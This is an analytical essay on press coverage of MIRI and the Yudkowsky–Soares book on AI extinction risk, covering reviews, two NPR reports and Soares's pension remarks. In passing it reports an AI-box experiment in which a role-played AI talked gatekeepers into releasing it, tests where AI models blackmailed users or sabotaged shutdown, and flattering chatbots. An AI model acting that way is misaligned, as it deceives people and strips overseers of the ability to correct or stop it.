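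Wood opens with an experiment that Yudkowsky ran in 2002 to test whether people could keep a dangerous AI locked up. A person played the AI over online chat and had two hours to persuade a "gatekeeper" to let it out, with nothing of value to offer. Although the gatekeepers knew the AI was supposed to be dangerous, at least two released it. The story vividly illustrates how a human guard could fail, but the gatekeepers were playing a game and had little to lose by giving in. Without the number of attempts, readers also can't tell how often persuasion works.

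Other reviewers took the danger seriously without accepting the prediction. Steven Levy reviewed the book for Wired under the headline "The Doomers Who Insist AI Will Kill Us All". He thought the authors' plan for stopping AI was even less likely than the catastrophe they predicted. His gut feeling was that their scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but he added that he couldn't be sure, and he mentioned a study in which an AI had contemplated blackmail. David Shariatmadari, The Guardian's nonfiction books editor, found the book clear but its conclusions "hard to swallow", and he recommended it to anyone who cares about the future. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that things were worrying "but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest".

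Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic, "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", was the harshest in a large American magazine. Becker, whose own book attacks Silicon Valley's visions of the future, wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares are earnest and not grifters, but "just wrong", and that they make no scientific case based on evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a similar complaint about "a daisy chain of thought experiments". In 2007, when the institute planned to build a friendly AI first, Reason had told its readers to hope for and support its efforts. The institute now wants a government ban, which a libertarian magazine was unlikely to support.

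The demand for evidence is reasonable, but nobody can study a superintelligence before one exists, so the evidence has to be sought for particular steps of the argument. There is some evidence that training produces behaviour its designers didn't want. Examples include the blackmail study and chatbots that flatter users so much that some become delusional, even after companies tried to correct the problem. There is much less evidence that a more capable system with unwanted goals would beat every attempt to contain it. Yudkowsky and Soares support that step mostly by analogy, and Becker's objection is strongest there.

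### "Unable to update their priors"

The most searching hostile review came from within the community that MIRI helped create. In *More Was Possible*, published in Asterisk, a magazine associated with effective altruism, Clara Collier observed that roughly the first two-thirds of the book restates a case that Yudkowsky and his circle made mostly between 2005 and 2008. AI safety has since become a thriving field in which many researchers accept the basics of MIRI's view and plenty of others don't, and Collier thought the book had too little to offer people who knew this. She called it less coherent than the authors' earlier work, with premises they don't fully explain. Yudkowsky made his name teaching people to revise their priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing new evidence, and Collier concluded that "both authors are persistently unable to update their priors".

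Collier's point goes beyond repetition, because AI itself changed. In 2001 the institute planned to write its AI in its own programming language, but the companies that eventually succeeded trained theirs on huge quantities of text. A commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post had searched and asked around but could not find out when or why Yudkowsky changed his mind about which method would work. If he expected the same disaster first from one kind of AI and then from a very different one, a skeptic may suspect that he settled on the conclusion before he had the arguments for it.

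A good reply to this suspicion is that the change in method made the old worry worse. The worry was that programmers would state a hand-written AI's goal slightly wrong, and they can't state a trained AI's goal at all. This defends the conclusion, but it doesn't excuse the authors from explaining the history. Yudkowsky answered Collier on X.

In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Sigal Samuel of Vox compares reading the book to looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. She found the book's case "alarmingly compelling," then felt the same about the case that AI is a normal technology like electricity. Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to say which of two arguments is stronger. She concluded that these were worldviews, in which assumptions, evidence and values support one another, and that readers have to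 examine the parts of each separately. Her essay applies this to both camps, although its headline describes only the "doomers" as selling a worldview.

Samuel also interviewed both authors. Soares put the chance of extinction "above 95 percent" and objected to the word "risk". He said that people in a car heading for a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk" but shout at the driver to stop. This is a reply to reviewers who wanted him to sound less certain, but it assumes that everyone can already see the danger. Soares uses much the same comparison on NPR, in Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*.

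### The authors and their motives

Several reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book about AI focused on Yudkowsky himself. Watkins (2025) did so at greatest length in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, published in the New Statesman. He thinks the book was meant to "sane-wash" Yudkowsky by making a man with alarming opinions and friends look like an ordinary airport-bookstall author. He points to Peter Thiel's early funding and to the joke about Roko's Basilisk over which Elon Musk and Grimes bonded. He mentions the praise from Fry and Grimes but leaves out the praise from Bernanke and Bengio.

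Watkins mainly argues that Yudkowsky is really writing about death. Yudkowsky's younger brother Yehuda died in 2004, aged nineteen, and Yudkowsky wrote a bitter eulogy that refused any comfort and gave $1,800 to his own institute in Yehuda's memory. Watkins finds this moving, and he may well be right about what drives Yudkowsky. But people can have private reasons for believing something true. A man who hates death is more likely than most to notice a threat to everyone's life, and perhaps also to imagine one. Watkins admits he can't say whether AI will kill everyone, which is what the book is about.

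In The Washington Post, Grace Byron accepted that the authors know their subject but thought the book read as if "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored" had written it. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, posted his irritation on social media as he read the book. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, he then invited Becker to discuss everything about it that had annoyed them.

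The simplest motive to suspect is a desire for royalties, but the authors said in advance that they would never "see a dime" unless sales dramatically exceeded their expectations. MIRI confirmed in December that the book had cost far more than it earned. This doesn't rule out every motive, since a bestseller also helps an organization attract donors, and the campaign's website links to MIRI's fundraiser above the title. But the charge of selling doom for money is weak, and Becker never made it, despite his scorn.

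An objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's tone grew more serious in April 2026. After the attack on Sam Altman's house, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A post about a bestseller is weak evidence that the book moved anyone to violence, and Lehane works for a company whose main project Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop. But blunt language still exposes MIRI to this criticism, and MIRI chose it deliberately. Astral Codex Ten describes a long disagreement between MIRI, which believes the public is tired of cautious, tested messages, and campaigners who think moderation preserves access to government and industry.

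### A chore, or a thriller

The authors open many chapters with a parable. In one, alien birds discuss the right number of stones for a nest, and another has Aztec warriors who have never heard of guns. The middle part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which reduces the human population with a series of artificial pandemics. Book Marks (2025), a digest of reviews, quotes one critic who thought the parables sometimes "read like gibberish". Watkins, who disliked nearly everything else, called the three chapters about Sable the best in the book, but Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to MIRI, disliked them.

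Reviewers' opinions of the writing had little to do with whether they believed the argument. Among the reviewers in the table, Jacob Aron of New Scientist thought the effort would be better spent on problems such as climate change. Ian Leslie of The Observer doubted that superintelligence was near or would probably be fatal. Anjana Ahuja chose the book for The Guardian's list of the year's best science writing.

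| Reviewer | The argument | The writing |
|---|---|---|
| Whipple | credible | like a thriller at times |
| Ahuja | "chillingly plausible" | "surprisingly readable" |
| Transformer | should be a wake-up call | "such a chore to read" |
| Leslie | not convinced | "clarity, verve, and barely suppressed glee" |
| Marcus | "deeply flawed" | thoughtful and entertaining |
| Aron | "fatally flawed" | "extremely readable" |
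| Becker | "just wrong" | "tendentious and rambling" |

Publishers Weekly called the book a "frightening warning that deserves to be reckoned with", but made the more useful criticism that it presents very few opposing views. MIRI's answer is an online supplement, which it calls expansive, where a determined reader can follow an objection further than a short book allows. But most people who buy a short book won't look for a supplement online, and they need the objections most.

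### Small errors, and what they do

An article on Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, says that Yudkowsky and Soares founded MIRI together in 2005, and misspells Yudkowsky's name as "Yudkowski". The institute was founded in 2000, without Soares. The 2005 date may come from its move to California that February. The mistake about Soares is easy to make, because the media kit calls Yudkowsky "the co-founder" of MIRI without saying with whom, and puts Soares's biography next. Readers who believe it will think that Soares shares responsibility for the years when the institute wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence.

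Watkins writes that Yudkowsky started LessWrong before he founded the institute, but the website grew out of essays that he began writing only later, in 2006. Watkins's best example of Yudkowsky hiding his opinions is that there is "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". But in 2023 Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes that a nuclear power might retaliate against, and he didn't propose nuclear strikes. He hasn't hidden his support for force either, since Samuel reports that he and his co-author still want governments to bomb data centres if necessary.

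Stephen Marche reviewed the book for The New York Times on 27 August, together with *The AI Con* by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who think AI is mostly hype. He compared Yudkowsky and Soares's book to a Scientology manual and said reading it was like being stuck in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. He also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never define superintelligence. They define it on page 4, according to an online index of Scott Alexander's posts titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

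Reason's most damaging mistake is to drop the "if" from the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The magazine says Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone, and supports this by quoting their statement that they do not mean it as hyperbole. A few lines after that statement, in a passage reproduced on the campaign's website, they write that the situation is "not hopeless" because people can still prevent the creation of superintelligence, which is the aim of their campaign. They also limit their prediction to machines built with anything like current techniques and understanding.

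Headlines also dropped the "if" in the book's title. The Times ran "AI — it's going to kill us all", and New Scientist ran "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says". Publishers Weekly listed the subtitle as "Why Superhuman AI *Will* Kill Us All", but the published cover has "Would". The authors share some responsibility, because they chose a title that most people will remember by its last two words, "Everyone Dies".

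MIRI also made a mistake in its fundraising post, writing that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research into making superintelligence safe. This contradicts what Muehlhauser told supporters in 2012 about twelve years of movement-building. A reporter who relied on the post would miss the Summits and the essays.

### A campaign's portraits

Because MIRI gave them a book, most writers had to describe its contents, whereas McCullagh and the New York Observer had written mostly about people. Samuel and Kraus critiqued the book's argument in detail, and even Levy, who offered a gut feeling, was responding to its claim. The book also had two authors, so Soares spoke for himself in Vox. In the spring of 2023, few reports had mentioned anyone at MIRI except Yudkowsky.

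The change comes more from the kind of article than from good publicity. Roose's profile, written in the same month and with the same access, was mostly about Yudkowsky's life and manner. Watkins had the book and still wrote about the man. The campaign did not make the verdicts kinder either. Becker and Marche, who had read the book, were at least as rude as McCullagh's anonymous researcher.

The Atlantic published three views of MIRI within about a month. Wong (2025) wrote on 21 August, in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, that the industry's apocalyptic voices were becoming more panicked and harder to dismiss. The magazine then printed a long extract from the book's second chapter and, three days after the book came out, Becker's attack.

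MIRI chose fourteen names for a strip headed "Mentioned in" on the campaign's website, from CNN and the BBC to War Room, Steve Bannon's podcast, on which Soares appeared. The strip includes Wired and The Atlantic without indicating what Levy or Becker thought of the book. It includes The New York Times only for Hard Fork, the podcast that interviewed Yudkowsky, and not for Marche's review. "Mentioned" is accurate, but visitors will probably take the names as recommendations. MIRI was more open with donors, telling them that journalists' reactions were "often polarized", with some hailing the book and others dismissing it. The New Yorker did recommend it, in its list of the best books of the year so far.

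Kevin Canfield recommended the book in the San Francisco Chronicle, and Stephen Council wrote about MIRI for SFGATE that September. MIRI named Canfield's review and Whipple's in The Times among its favourites.

### What MIRI counted as success

MIRI (2025) described the campaign on 1 December, in the post that opened its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, which was within the range of its annual spending from 2019 to 2024 ($5.4 million to $7.7 million). It gave no separate figure for the book.

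MIRI's budget for 2026 allows a rough guess at the upper limit of what the book campaign cost. MIRI planned to spend $3.2 million of about $8 million, or 40 percent, on outreach, including $2 million for salaries. If outreach took the same share in 2025, it cost about $2.8 million, which would cover everything the communications staff did, not only the book.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of MIRI's projects and their costs, so that donors could judge future projects by past ones. An employee, giving a personal opinion, answered that MIRI doesn't publish complete lists because it wants to stay free to try odd experiments that each have a small chance of working. The employee added that donors who prefer a known product should give MIRI less money. The employee also wrote that the book "feels like a slam dunk", and that the research push that ended in 2020 or 2021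 had been the right bet but produced essentially nothing.

MIRI's evidence that the book worked is encouraging but weak. Interviews with the authors received millions of views. Members of Congress, whom MIRI didn't name, said that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, though this may have been politeness. Conversations with policymakers also felt more productive than a year before. MIRI added that it was too early to be confident and that it didn't yet know how much of this would lead to action. The same post lists an opening for someone to measure which kinds of communication and which arguments were effective.

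MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million of its $6 million goal, before a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. About 350 people gave, of whom 195 were new donors. The book probably brought in some of them, though MIRI would have expected new donors anyway because it hadn't asked for money since 2019.

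MIRI continued to use the book and later gave away 1,000 electronic copies. In the autumn of 2026, MIRI declared that the global conversation about AI had begun. It cited the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from chief executives and more than a thousand employees, and a series of incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue. Those events frightened people who had never heard of Yudkowsky or Soares, though readers of the book would already have had an explanation for them.

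## One NPR reporter in 2011 and 2025

Few journalists have reported on the institute more than once. Martin Kaste, a correspondent for the American public radio network NPR, reported on it twice for the programme *All Things Considered*. His first report, "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?", aired on 11 January 2011, when the institute still had its old name and drew attention mainly through its Summits. His second aired on 24 September 2025, eight days after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book.

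### Apartments in Berkeley

In 2011 the institute's staff worked out of apartments in Berkeley. Kaste visited them there and gave more of his report to Keefe Roedersheimer, a research fellow, than to Yudkowsky, whom he quoted once. Most writers since McCullagh had given Yudkowsky more space than his colleagues.

The title borrows a phrase from I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The institute was concerned entirely with that condition, which the title only hints at with its question mark.

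Kaste used film clips to bring listeners in. *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI* (arundelo, 2011) linked to the report on LessWrong, where one reader was unimpressed that it began with HAL. The same reader laughed at hearing that people at the institute hate it when you quote *The Terminator*, because the report had just quoted it. Another reader defended HAL as a decent portrayal of AI by film standards. The defense has some merit, since HAL kills the astronauts after learning that they mean to disconnect it, which is close to the off-switch problem. But a clip of a machine resisting can't explain why a machine without fear or pride would resist.

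In 2001 Yudkowsky had complained that there was too much about him in Wired News. The 2011 NPR story quoted him only once, and the quotation included the words "intergalactic civilization", which made another LessWrong reader cringe. The reader thought it sounded too much like science fiction for even the brightest of NPR's audience. Someone replied that a charity with "Singularity" in its name had already lost the academics, and that ordinary people would rather hear about a doomed intergalactic civilization than read a treatise on friendly AI.

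The reader who cringed still thought NPR had taken the idea more seriously than earlier coverage had, partly because the report suggested that mainstream researchers were starting to consider the dangers. Kaste's skeptic was Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a better choice than the anonymous researcher of 2001 because he had looked into the question. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, he had brought together a panel of researchers on AI's long-term future, which reported in 2009 that its members were mostly skeptical of an intelligence explosion.

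Thiel appears in the report as the institute's rich supporter. Five weeks before the broadcast, on 7 December 2010, his foundation had invited Silicon Valley entrepreneurs to hear short presentations from eight nonprofit organizations, including the institute. The Santa Fe Institute, which also presented, put the audience at about 300. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* put it nearer 200 and reported that Thiel's foundation would match whatever each guest gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 for each organization. If every guest had given the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at least $1,000, the match would have come to $200,000 to $300,000, a large sum for the institute.

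A writer for Singularity Hub, a website about new technology, complained that the report led with fear. The complaint is fair about HAL and the Terminator, but less fair about the institute, whose staff really did fear a disaster. A cheerful report would have suited Kurzweil's views better than theirs.

### A dating app and a cliff

The host, Ari Shapiro, introduced the 2025 report by recalling that in 2011 NPR had profiled an organization preparing for a machine "so smart it might decide to get rid of slower-witted humans". He said this was science fiction back then. Kaste had returned to ask the same people how they now rated humanity's chances.

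Kaste's 2025 report uses no film clips. It opens at a demo night in San Francisco, where developers show new AI products in the hope of attracting investors. Jonathan Liu describes Cupidly, a program that used the dating app Hinge on a person's behalf. He shut it down after Hinge began banning people who used it. Liu hopes that superintelligence will bring a utopia in which nobody has to work. Kaste asks for his "p(doom)", a half-joking term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and Liu says about 50 percent. When Kaste points out that he is smiling, Liu answers that there is nothing anyone can do about it.

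Liu's estimate is at least five times Roose's, and he gives it while promoting an AI start-up. Kaste then mentions that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement in 2023 acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI". In 2011 Kaste had found this worry among a few people in Berkeley apartments, but by 2025 he could find it at a product launch and among the heads of AI companies.

Kaste introduces MIRI as "the newer name for an AI alignment organization" that NPR had first visited in 2011. Soares, its president, says that he spent about ten years trying to work out how to make AI go well, and that it has been going poorly. Kaste explains that Soares and "another MIRI colleague" have given up on alignment and written a book that begs humanity to stop. He never names the colleague, who is Yudkowsky. "Given up" accurately describes their own research but could mislead, because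 MIRI doesn't regard alignment as impossible.

Kaste states the problem well. If companies build something smarter than people, he asks, how will they keep it on our side? He also describes AI helping to improve AI until humans become "uncomprehending spectators" and then obstacles. This is closer to the institute's view than Shapiro's introduction, in which the machine decides to get rid of people because they are slow. But the story doesn't explain why an AI would not be on our side to begin with. NPR's web page says that machine learning has made alignment harder but not why. The book's explanation, that trainers can't choose exactly what an AI will want, would have fit in one sentence.

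Most of Kaste's questions concern what people believe and how they feel about it. He asks Liu for a number and asks Soares whether everything around them could really be gone in a few years. Soares replies that it could take a couple of years or a dozen. Kaste also asks two students whether people at Berkeley think their lives are about to end. These questions suit radio, where listeners can learn something from a pause or a laugh, but none of them addresses whether Soares is right.

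### The people who disagree in 2025

Nobody who rejects the argument outright speaks in the second report. Kaste summarizes such critics himself, whereas in 2011 he put Horvitz on the air. Some, he reports, say that current training methods can't produce even human-level intelligence, and others that the doomers are unwittingly hyping the technology. He mentions the "useful idiots" article in The Atlantic without naming Becker, who wrote it. Radio listeners would have heard only this summary, but Kaste's web page partly makes up for that with a reading list that includes Becker's article, an extract from the book, research by METR (an organization that measures what AI systems can do) and an analysis of experts' doubts that superhuman AI will arrive soon.

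The doubters who do speak are two members of a Berkeley student club devoted to AI safety. Adi Mehta is more worried about something he can already see, which is that he can't remember the last assignment he did without AI. Natalia Trounce thinks doom is possible but unlikely. When Kaste mentions a three-year deadline, she says that if it were that close, it would have happened already. The remark is offhand and the argument is weak, since an event can be close without having happened yet.

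In 2011 a LessWrong reader suggested introducing the public to more obvious threats first, such as mass unemployment, on the theory that people who learned enough would come to recognize the deeper one. He had tried to steer the discussion on NPR's website that way, without success. Mehta and Trounce have learned a good deal about AI and still put the nearer problems first. Two students can't refute a theory about the public, but it should have applied to people like them.

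Two other speakers discuss whether anyone could stop the race. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying organization, sees some interest in Washington in measuring the risks and deciding what warning would justify something as drastic as a pause. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, doubts that governments will restrict AI. He says Elon Musk might reason that building superintelligence may kill everyone, but that if he holds back, OpenAI will build it a week or so later, so going ahead does humanity almost no additional harm. American leaders can reason the same way about China.

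This reasoning holds only if the others are certain to continue. An international halt that each side could verify would remove that certainty, so Miller's account of why restrictions are unlikely is also the best argument in the report for the treaty MIRI wants. Kaste doesn't make this connection, and he mentions only "government intervention", never a treaty.

Miller has also put off a risky operation on a potentially fatal condition in his brain. If superhuman AI kills everyone within a few years, the operation would gain him little, and if it spares people, it may offer him a safer treatment. Waiting is the better choice in both cases, as long as the AI arrives soon. His decision shows that he means what he says about AI, but it is not evidence that he is right.

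### The two reports side by side

| | 2011 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The founder | Kaste quotes Yudkowsky once | Kaste calls him a "colleague" and leaves out his name |
| The money | Thiel appears as a supporter | Kaste doesn't mention MIRI's funding |
| Who vouches or doubts | Thiel supports the institute; Horvitz doubts | AI company chiefs acknowledge the risk; Kaste paraphrases the critics; two students doubt |
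| The argument | Film clips and Roedersheimer's account | Alignment, self-improving AI and the race between companies |

Some of the changes came from listeners' greater familiarity with AI. Kaste could open with Cupidly because listeners already knew what an AI product was, whereas in 2011 the closest thing most of them had encountered was HAL. This familiarity also weakened an objection that was popular in 2011. Ten days after the first broadcast, Munkittrick (2011) argued in Discover magazine, in *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, that a superintelligence would be harmless because it had no hands. Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, feared that it could remove the atmosphere, but Munkittrick argued that it would need people to do the work. Munkittrick also argued that a sensible developer would keep it on a closed network, and thought it "preposterous" that the scientists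 who built it would let it trick them into releasing it.

Cupidly is a trivial program, but it operated outside any closed network, inside another company's service, because people had asked it to, without being tricked. Munkittrick's advice not to worry until robots do all the work still has some force, since factories need people and Hinge did manage to keep Cupidly's users out. His assumption that developers would want to keep AI shut in has held up worse than the rest of his case.

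Critics had also reversed one of their charges. In the 2011 LessWrong discussion, a reader quoted the AI researcher Eray Özkural, who complained that the institute was making his field's code look like "a nuclear warhead" and asked whether it was trying to stop researchers from getting funding. By 2025 critics complained that talk of doom helps AI companies by making AI look more powerful than it is. The two complaints could both be right at different times, if fear deters investors from a technology that doesn't work yet and attracts them to one that does. But the critics gave no evidence about investors for either complaint, and the boom by 2025 shows that the institute's warnings had not cut off the field's funding.

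An anonymous commenter in the same discussion had told the institute that it could win respect either as part of AI research, by persuading academics, or as a policy group, by allying with people who worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons. MIRI tried the first approach for most of the 2010s and had turned to the second by 2025, when Kaste returned. Roedersheimer was a research fellow, but in 2025 Kaste interviewed MIRI's president, who was promoting a book, and a lobbyist.

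It's harder to explain why the 2025 report leaves out Yudkowsky and MIRI's funding. Thiel may be missing because he no longer paid for MIRI's work, or because he wasn't relevant to a report about a new book. Yudkowsky may be missing because MIRI offered Soares, or because Kaste wanted one main voice in a short feature. The technology, the institute and the public all changed between the broadcasts, and two reports aren't enough to separate their effects. Kaste went back to MIRI because he had been there before, so its central place in the second report isn't evidence that a reporter starting afresh in 2025 would have chosen it. NPR still described Kaste's subjects as a "small but dedicated band".

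NPR also covered the subject outside Kaste's reports. Between his two reports, two academics wrote about superintelligence for its science and culture blog. Gleiser (2012), a physicist, imagined people living as software and warned them to keep backup copies in case an evil mind deleted them. Noë (2015), a philosopher, called the Singularity a fantasy and wondered whether machines smarter than people might also be more reasonable, a hope Horgan also put to Yudkowsky. After Kaste's second report, Ben Bradford, an NPR journalist, made a 39-minute podcast of the case for AI risk by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Grace (2026), in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, was thrilled with it and admitted that she had kept putting off a short version of her own.

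## Nate Soares as the institute's public face, 2025–2026

In Kaste's second NPR report, Soares spoke for MIRI, and Yudkowsky was mentioned as a colleague but not named. Others also interviewed Soares during the book campaign. In the autumn of 2026, news sites published articles about him in English, French, Romanian, Lithuanian and Slovenian, most of them about his pension.

### A remark in The Atlantic

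Wong opened his Atlantic feature on AI "doomers", published on 21 August 2025, by reporting that Soares puts no money into his 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account. "I just don't expect the world to be around," Soares said. Wong paired him with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who gave a different reason. Hendrycks expected that by the time he could draw on retirement savings "everything is fully automated", and added, "if we're around". Wong saw the doomers moving towards "a sort of fatalism".

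Futurism retold the story under the label "AI Death Cult". In *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, Tangermann writes that Soares assumed AI had already guaranteed humanity's end, and that Hendrycks also expected people to be gone by the time he retired. Soares had only said what he expected, and Hendrycks had qualified his remark with "if". The rest of the article is more sympathetic. Tangermann mentions AI models that blackmailed users in tests and one that sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism, and he writes that the doomers' scenario is "not looking like pure fiction anymore".

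### The interview with Nicholas Thompson

Fourteen months later Soares repeated the remark to Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, on the podcast *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. Several news sites credited the interview to the magazine. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* dates the interview to 21 October 2026 and says that Thompson makes the podcast independently of The Atlantic's editorial staff.

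Gioino (2026) recounted Soares's conversation with Thompson at length in Fortune, in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Soares said he did not save for retirement and had not paid into his Google retirement account "for a decade". Thompson asked whether he saw more than a 50 percent chance that humans would be gone in ten years, and he said yes. He added that he was doing everything he could to prevent this, and said, "I don't think it's inevitable."

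The year before, Soares had told Vox that the chance of extinction was "above 95 percent". The two figures needn't conflict, since the new one covers only the next ten years and it's possible that nobody will build a superintelligence in that time. He compared his confidence to being sure he would lose a chess game to Magnus Carlsen without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate. This is a fair answer to people who ask exactly how an AI would kill everyone, but it doesn't address whether an AI would act against us in the first place.

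Thompson objected that even the best AI systems still have many shortcomings. Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’* reports that Soares answered that horses watching the first cars could have listed all the things a car couldn't do yet. The comparison shows that present limits may not last, but not that AI will get past them, since plenty of other inventions stalled. His better evidence was that AI systems are completing longer and longer tasks.

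Soares also said "I can imagine being in favor of air strikes on Canadian data centers" if Canada had a real chance of building a superintelligence, and likened this to American strikes on Iran's uranium enrichment sites. Canada is an easy example because it has no nuclear weapons. Critics of Yudkowsky's Time essay had worried about an attack on China or the United States, where retaliation could kill millions. A similar sentence had made headlines around the world in 2023, but Gioino put Soares's remark near the end of her article, and the headline was about the pension.

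### What the headlines made of it

The story spread quickly. The Romanian news site Digi24 credited its article, *Un expert în tehnologie a renunțat să mai economisească pentru pensie*, to Yahoo Tech, which had taken the story from Business Insider. Futurism ran it a second time in Wilkins (2026), *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*. The personal-finance site Moneywise published Esposito (2026), *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity*, the French Journal du Geek published Pujol (2026), *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite*, and the Slovenian tabloid Slovenske novice published *Strokovnjak za umetno inteligenco prenehal varčevati*.

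The table compares the headlines with the text beneath them. The last two headlines are in translation.

| Article | What the headline claims | What the article reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gioino | He doesn't save "because he's an 'AI kills all humans guy'" | He used the phrase to explain that job losses weren't his main worry |
| Wilkins | He is "So Sure We're All Going to Die" | A chance of over 50 percent within ten years, which he doesn't call inevitable |
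| Esposito | He is "so sure AI will destroy humanity" | Odds of over 50 percent |
| IBTimes UK | He "halts" his retirement savings | He has contributed nothing for a decade |
| Pujol | He "no longer believes in the future" | AI could wipe out humanity before he retires |
| Slovenske novice | "AI will kill us all in the next 10 years", as a quotation | A chance of more than 50 percent |

Editors repeatedly presented a probability as a certainty. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 60 percent is very worried but also thinks it may well not happen. Soares works for an organization that campaigns to improve the odds, which would be pointless if he were "so sure" of disaster.

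The articles were often careful, including some that were several steps removed from the interview. Digi24 calls the estimate subjective and says there is no evidence that present systems could cause extinction. *Un fost inginer Google a renunțat să mai economisească pentru pensie*, from the Romanian television channel site A1.ro, points out that Soares stopped adding to his savings but didn't withdraw them. IBTimes UK tells readers that his choice gives them no reason to abandon their own financial planning. A second IBTimes UK article, *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years*, explains that an AI without any hostility might still treat people as obstacles because they could limit its resources, change its goals or shut it down. The New York Times profile did not include this off-switch argument.

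### Is it a good bet?

The word "halts" in the first IBTimes UK headline suggests that something happened in October 2026 to change Soares's mind. But he left Google in 2014, and because 401(k) contributions come out of wages, he could not have contributed to Google's plan after that. His choice not to save elsewhere is unusual, but he was in his twenties when he stopped, more than thirty years from retirement, and could have made that choice without believing that the world would end by 2026. Journalists who explained a decision from about 2016 with an estimate from 2026 attributed to him a more precise forecast than he had made.

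Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, treated the story as a lesson in personal finance for the website 24/7 Wall St. Tiarsmith warned that Soares will be in trouble if he's wrong, and that people who stop saving also give up their employer's matching contributions. The matching argument may hold even at Soares's own odds. Suppose that a worker sees a 60 percent chance of extinction before retirement, that the employer matches each dollar, and that investments double the money by then. A dollar saved becomes four dollars in the 40 percent of cases where the worker lives to spend it, so it is worth $1.60 on average.

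The sum leaves out what the worker could do with the dollar now, and it assumes that a survivor will need the money. Elon Musk, whom many of the October articles contrasted with Soares, doubts that assumption. In January 2026 he told people not to worry about saving for retirement, because AI and robots would make everyone rich. Given both men's predictions, savings would be useful mainly if AI neither killed people nor made them rich. The worldwide halt MIRI wants would produce that outcome, so Soares would most need his pension if his campaign succeeded. His choice not to save therefore suggests that he doubts it will, although a person can work hard for something unlikely, as Yudkowsky advised everyone at MIRI to do in his "death with dignity" post.

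Not everyone who worries about AI lives this way. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, and the two early replies both argued against stopping. One said that a person who expects an 80 percent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20 percent. These replies make "Death Cult" look like a poor label, though two comments can't represent a whole community.

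*„Nustojau taupyti pensijai“*, from the Lithuanian television channel site TV3.lt, reports that online critics called Soares a millionaire talking about not saving, and adds that nobody has published data on his wealth. His wealth matters because a rich man risks little by not saving. American charities disclose their leaders' pay in public tax filings, so a reporter could have learned his salary, though not what he owns.

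### The engineer and the founder

Reporters had usually introduced Yudkowsky by mentioning his age, schooling or hat. Soares has a degree in computer science and economics and worked for Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI, and headline writers emphasized Google. Esposito writes that Soares, as a former Google engineer, had "firsthand insights into the latest developments in AI capabilities". He left Google eight years before the release of ChatGPT, so any insights from his time there are now old. His roughly twelve years of alignment work at MIRI are better evidence that he knows the subject, but fewer readers have heard of MIRI than of Google.

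His manner also gives interviewers less material. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Co-Author Nate Soares*, Raskin first asked whether Soares was a fan of science fiction. "In a sense," Soares answered, adding that it wasn't a big part of his personality. He enjoyed the novels of Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea of the Singularity, and recalled that Vinge came to a 2015 alignment conference that Soares attended. Raskin then asked about the Terminator films. McCullagh had also framed Yudkowsky in terms of science fiction in 2001, when Yudkowsky's own account of his life supported it.

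Long interviews with Soares follow his argument more closely than the profiles do. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Mounk introduces him by his jobs and his book, without calling him a doomer, and goes through the book's reasoning with him step by step, starting with the premise that AI is "grown". In *Nate Soares*, Khan mentions the research agendas Soares wrote at MIRI, which few journalists do.

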